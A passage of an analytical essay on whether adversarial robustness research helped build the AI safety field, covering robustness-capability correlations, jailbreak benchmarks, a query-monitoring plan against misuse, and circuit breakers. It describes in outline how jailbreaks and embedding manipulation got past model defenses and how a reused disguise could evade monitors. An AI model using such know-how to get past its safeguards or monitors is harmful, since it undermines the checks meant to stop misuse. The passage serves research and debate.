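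"Pragmatic AI Safety" also argued for robustness research on the grounds that it rarely makes AI more capable in general. Many safety researchers worry that their work will speed up the development of dangerous systems. According to Hendrycks, nearly all methods for making image classifiers robust failed to improve their general ability, and adversarial training made it much worse. Automated attacks on text models didn't help general ability much either, though training on adversarial examples written by people seemed to. The posts also listed objections to robustness research: most of it dealt with a few kinds of image perturbation, little of it had carried over to text, and developers might not accept the loss of accuracy.

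### Rooms full of posters

The AI researcher Alex Ray was "a little bit sad" about the results of this popularity. At conferences, Ray had seen whole rooms of posters on variations of norm-bounded attacks and training. Basically all of them claimed that the work would help with safety, alignment, robustness or generalization, and Ray thought basically all of these claims were wrong.

The complaint is hard to check because nobody seems to have counted how many posters said what. But many papers on defenses had made security claims that Gilmer and colleagues could not match to any real attacker, so it would not be surprising if authors made claims about AI safety just as casually.

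Ray also called adversarial training "foremost a capabilities booster", because it removes the errors that developers can see and leaves the ones they can't. The remaining errors are a serious worry, but the claim about capabilities is wrong for images, where robust models nearly always lose clean accuracy. It may be right for text examples that people write by hand. Ray still saw some place for adversarial training in a broad toolkit, but didn't consider it a good path to aligned AGI.

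FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* was milder. It called work on better defenses "a relatively crowded area" of uncertain tractability and advised people to be selective. It suggested studying attacks with no limit on how much they change the input, systems that resemble advanced AI more closely than image classifiers do, and training that aims only to rule out catastrophes. It also warned against equating "safety" with "adversarial robustness", the way many people already equated "alignment" with training on human feedback.

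Hendrycks largely agreed about which parts of robustness research were neglected. His posts mention large models, attacks not specified in advance, and attackers with large budgets. The critics' best point is that recruiting researchers through prestige gave him little control over which part they chose, and the prestigious work was on norm-bounded attacks.

### Safetywashing

People can also label research as safety work when it only makes models better in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which was Hendrycks's idea, proposed a test for this. The team scored language models on a set of ordinary ability tests and combined each model's results into one number, using the direction in which the models' scores varied most. They then checked whether models with more general ability also did better on a given safety test.

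Their measure, Spearman's correlation, compares two rankings of the same n models. If no models tie and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. Four models differ by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/120, or 80 percent. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 percent as low. They measured image models' ability by accuracy on ImageNet.

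| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Real photographs that fooled an earlier network | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Text questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Text with typos, swapped words and similar changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Text with stronger word-level attacks | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreak strings found with gradients | −28.4% |
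| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Small perturbations, max norm 8/255 | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |

The top four tests are fixed lists of items that fooled older models. Models get better at them as they become more capable in general, so a company could present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety. ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks had helped to build, has the highest correlation with general capability. General capability doesn't help in the same way with jailbreaks or gradient attacks, so developers would need methods aimed specifically at robustness.

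This answers the criticism that PGD robustness is just another measure of general ability, but not Ray's complaint that small-perturbation research has little to do with aligning advanced AI. A correlation can't settle that, and Ren and colleagues themselves say that a low correlation doesn't show a test is good.

They suggest that the label spreads because papers from safety teams or well-known safety researchers get it by default, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want grants. They measured none of these. The third explanation is at least plausible for robustness, since most of Open Philanthropy's grants in the area were described with the same short phrase about improving AI safety and no explanation of how they would do so.

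Whether the "AI safety" label is misleading also depends on the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad one, under which protecting a malware detector from real criminals counts as AI safety without any argument about superintelligence. Even this definition excludes a paper that aims only at a higher leaderboard score.

### The argument from misuse

In December 2023, an essay by Aidan O'Gara, collected on LessWrong's *Adversarial Training* page, gave a different reason to value robustness: people might use a chatbot to help build a biological weapon. Most earlier arguments concerned a system that exploits its own reward model. A jailbreak can get around both a chatbot's refusals and the filters meant to catch jailbreaks. This argument holds only if the most dangerous models stay on companies' own servers, since robustness won't stop someone who has a copy of a model and can retrain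 it.

A researcher who worked on AI control, which tries to make AI systems safe to use even if they are working against their operators, replied that existing robustness was probably enough. A company could remove biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate model for biology questions. Several monitors would screen the queries, and people would review the most suspicious 0.1 percent. If an attacker needs 100 queries and each has a 5 percent chance of being flagged, then:

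chance of catching the attacker = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The company could then ban the user and call the police. An attacker who needed only 20 queries would be caught 64 percent of the time. The formula also assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught, but someone who found one reliable disguise could use it every time. The plan deals with this by banning people before they can learn what works.

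O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that it still relied on automated monitors, and that the company would have to pay more people if those monitors were less robust. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 queries that each take 15 seconds to read, paying someone $5 an hour to read them all costs $6.25. Robust filters might cut that cost by 90 or 99 percent. O'Gara conceded that simple monitoring might work fairly well, but said nobody had publicly built and tested such a system.

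They disagreed less about building the field. O'Gara argued only that robustness should count as useful safety research, not that it was the best choice for any particular person. He expected the field to grow to 10,000 people by the end of the decade, and doubted that they could all work on its most popular topics, interpretability and the supervision of superhuman systems. Even so, he thought robustness should make up no more than 5 or 10 percent of safety-focused researchers' work.

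The misuse argument has held up, since companies now screen their models' inputs and outputs. But it is an argument for research on language models, and gives little support to most of the earlier work on images.

### A change of mind about tractability

By 2024 Hendrycks had become much gloomier about images. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he said that robustness in vision had looked "almost hopeless", with gains of perhaps a percent or two a year on a toy task. The CIFAR-10 record fits this description, having risen by an average of about 1.8 points a year between 2020 and 2025. That progress was steady enough to make his rating of two defensible. At the same pace, though, the best model would need eight or nine more years to match the rough estimate of human performance.

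He was more hopeful about language models, largely because of a method he had worked on. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes training models so that when the internal signals behind a harmful answer appear, the output becomes incoherent. The method only makes the model fail, which is enough when the request is about weapons but would not help a classifier recognize a panda.

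Hendrycks thought circuit breakers might raise reliability from about 90 to 99 percent. In a contest that was still running, several hundred people had made perhaps 20,000 attempts over about three days without breaking the three models that used circuit breakers. He said he wouldn't be surprised if someone succeeded the next day, and that the contest tested only single prompts. Another team got past circuit breakers every time by directly altering the numbers that represent each input token. An ordinary chatbot user can't do that, but promising new defenses have often been broken.

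### What would have happened otherwise?

Robustness research was a good way to build the field only if it did more for AI safety than the same people and money would have done elsewhere. Nobody has measured this, but there is partial evidence on several of the relevant questions.

The most direct measure is how many more robustness researchers moved into AI safety than similar researchers in other areas. If 1 percent of 5,000 robustness researchers moved, and 0.8 percent of comparable image generation researchers did too, robustness added 10 people rather than 50. Both rates are invented because too few careers have been documented to estimate real ones.

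Counts of papers show how far the wider community took up AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three leading conferences since 2019. The share about AI safety rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, about a quarter of the way to Hendrycks's goal. Most of the rise came after 2023, when the share was still only 1.5 percent. It jumped to 4.2 percent in 2024, after chatbots had become widely used. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* also found a big jump in 2023, the last year of its data. If robustness had been the main route into safety, safety research would probably have grown more between 2018 and 2022, when research on image attacks was already very popular.

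The 2019 figure represents only nine papers. A single conference had accepted that many white-box defenses the year before, so the classifier must have left out most robustness research. By contrast, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, lists adversarial attacks among the most prominent themes in AI safety. If robustness papers count as safety papers, the strategy worked by definition, because everyone it drew into robustness research was already working on safety.

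Safety research has shifted toward robustness. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling together grew from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025, while interpretability and related work fell from 56 to about 33 percent. The paper attributes the change to the spread of chat models. Companies that release chatbots need people who can attack and defend them, and would have needed those people even if nobody had studied adversarial images, but the earlier research could have changed how quickly they became good at it.

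In an online debate about Redwood's injury classifier, one supporter of ordinary robustness research hoped that it would help build the AI safety field. He argued that AI safety would need people who can find the situations in which a model behaves badly and who understand the limits of such tests, so it made sense to practice. His opponent wanted measurements, arguing that common sense is a poor guide in deep learning. Later evidence mostly supports the first view. Researchers who had broken image defenses went on to break language model defenses with the same approach, and the team that developed circuit breakers, a language model defense, included Zico Kolter and Maksym Andriushchenko, who had both worked on robust image classifiers. The image defenses carried over less well. Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as an alternative to adversarial training, which they criticized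 for countering only specific attacks.

The habits of robustness research have not spread far beyond it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that checked alignment papers for several good practices. As expected given their subject, all the papers on robustness or red teaming tested the worst case. None of the papers on interpretability or on learning from human feedback did. No paper in any group had independent verification, though this check may miss verification of robustness work, which usually came later in someone else's paper. If the pattern holds beyond this pilot, the people who train and interpret models have not learned the most useful lesson of robustness research, which is to test the worst case.

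How much AI safety lost to robustness research depends on who did the work. It lost nothing when the work was done by machine learning researchers who would otherwise have tuned image classifiers for accuracy. But people already worried about advanced AI who spent a few years on norm bounds could have worked on reward models or tested language models instead, when very few people were doing either. O'Gara's limit of 5 or 10 percent makes sense for this second group. A few of them were probably needed in robustness to point others towards the more useful problems.

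Encouraging robustness research was a sensible bet in 2016, when alignment researchers had few problems that they could test on real networks and adversarial examples were one of the best. By 2021, when most of the robustness grants began and Hendrycks set out his strategy, language models offered other such problems, and he rated robustness among the most crowded topics in machine learning. Money for established image labs probably added little by then, and the better bet was to help people who were good at attacking classifiers start on language models.
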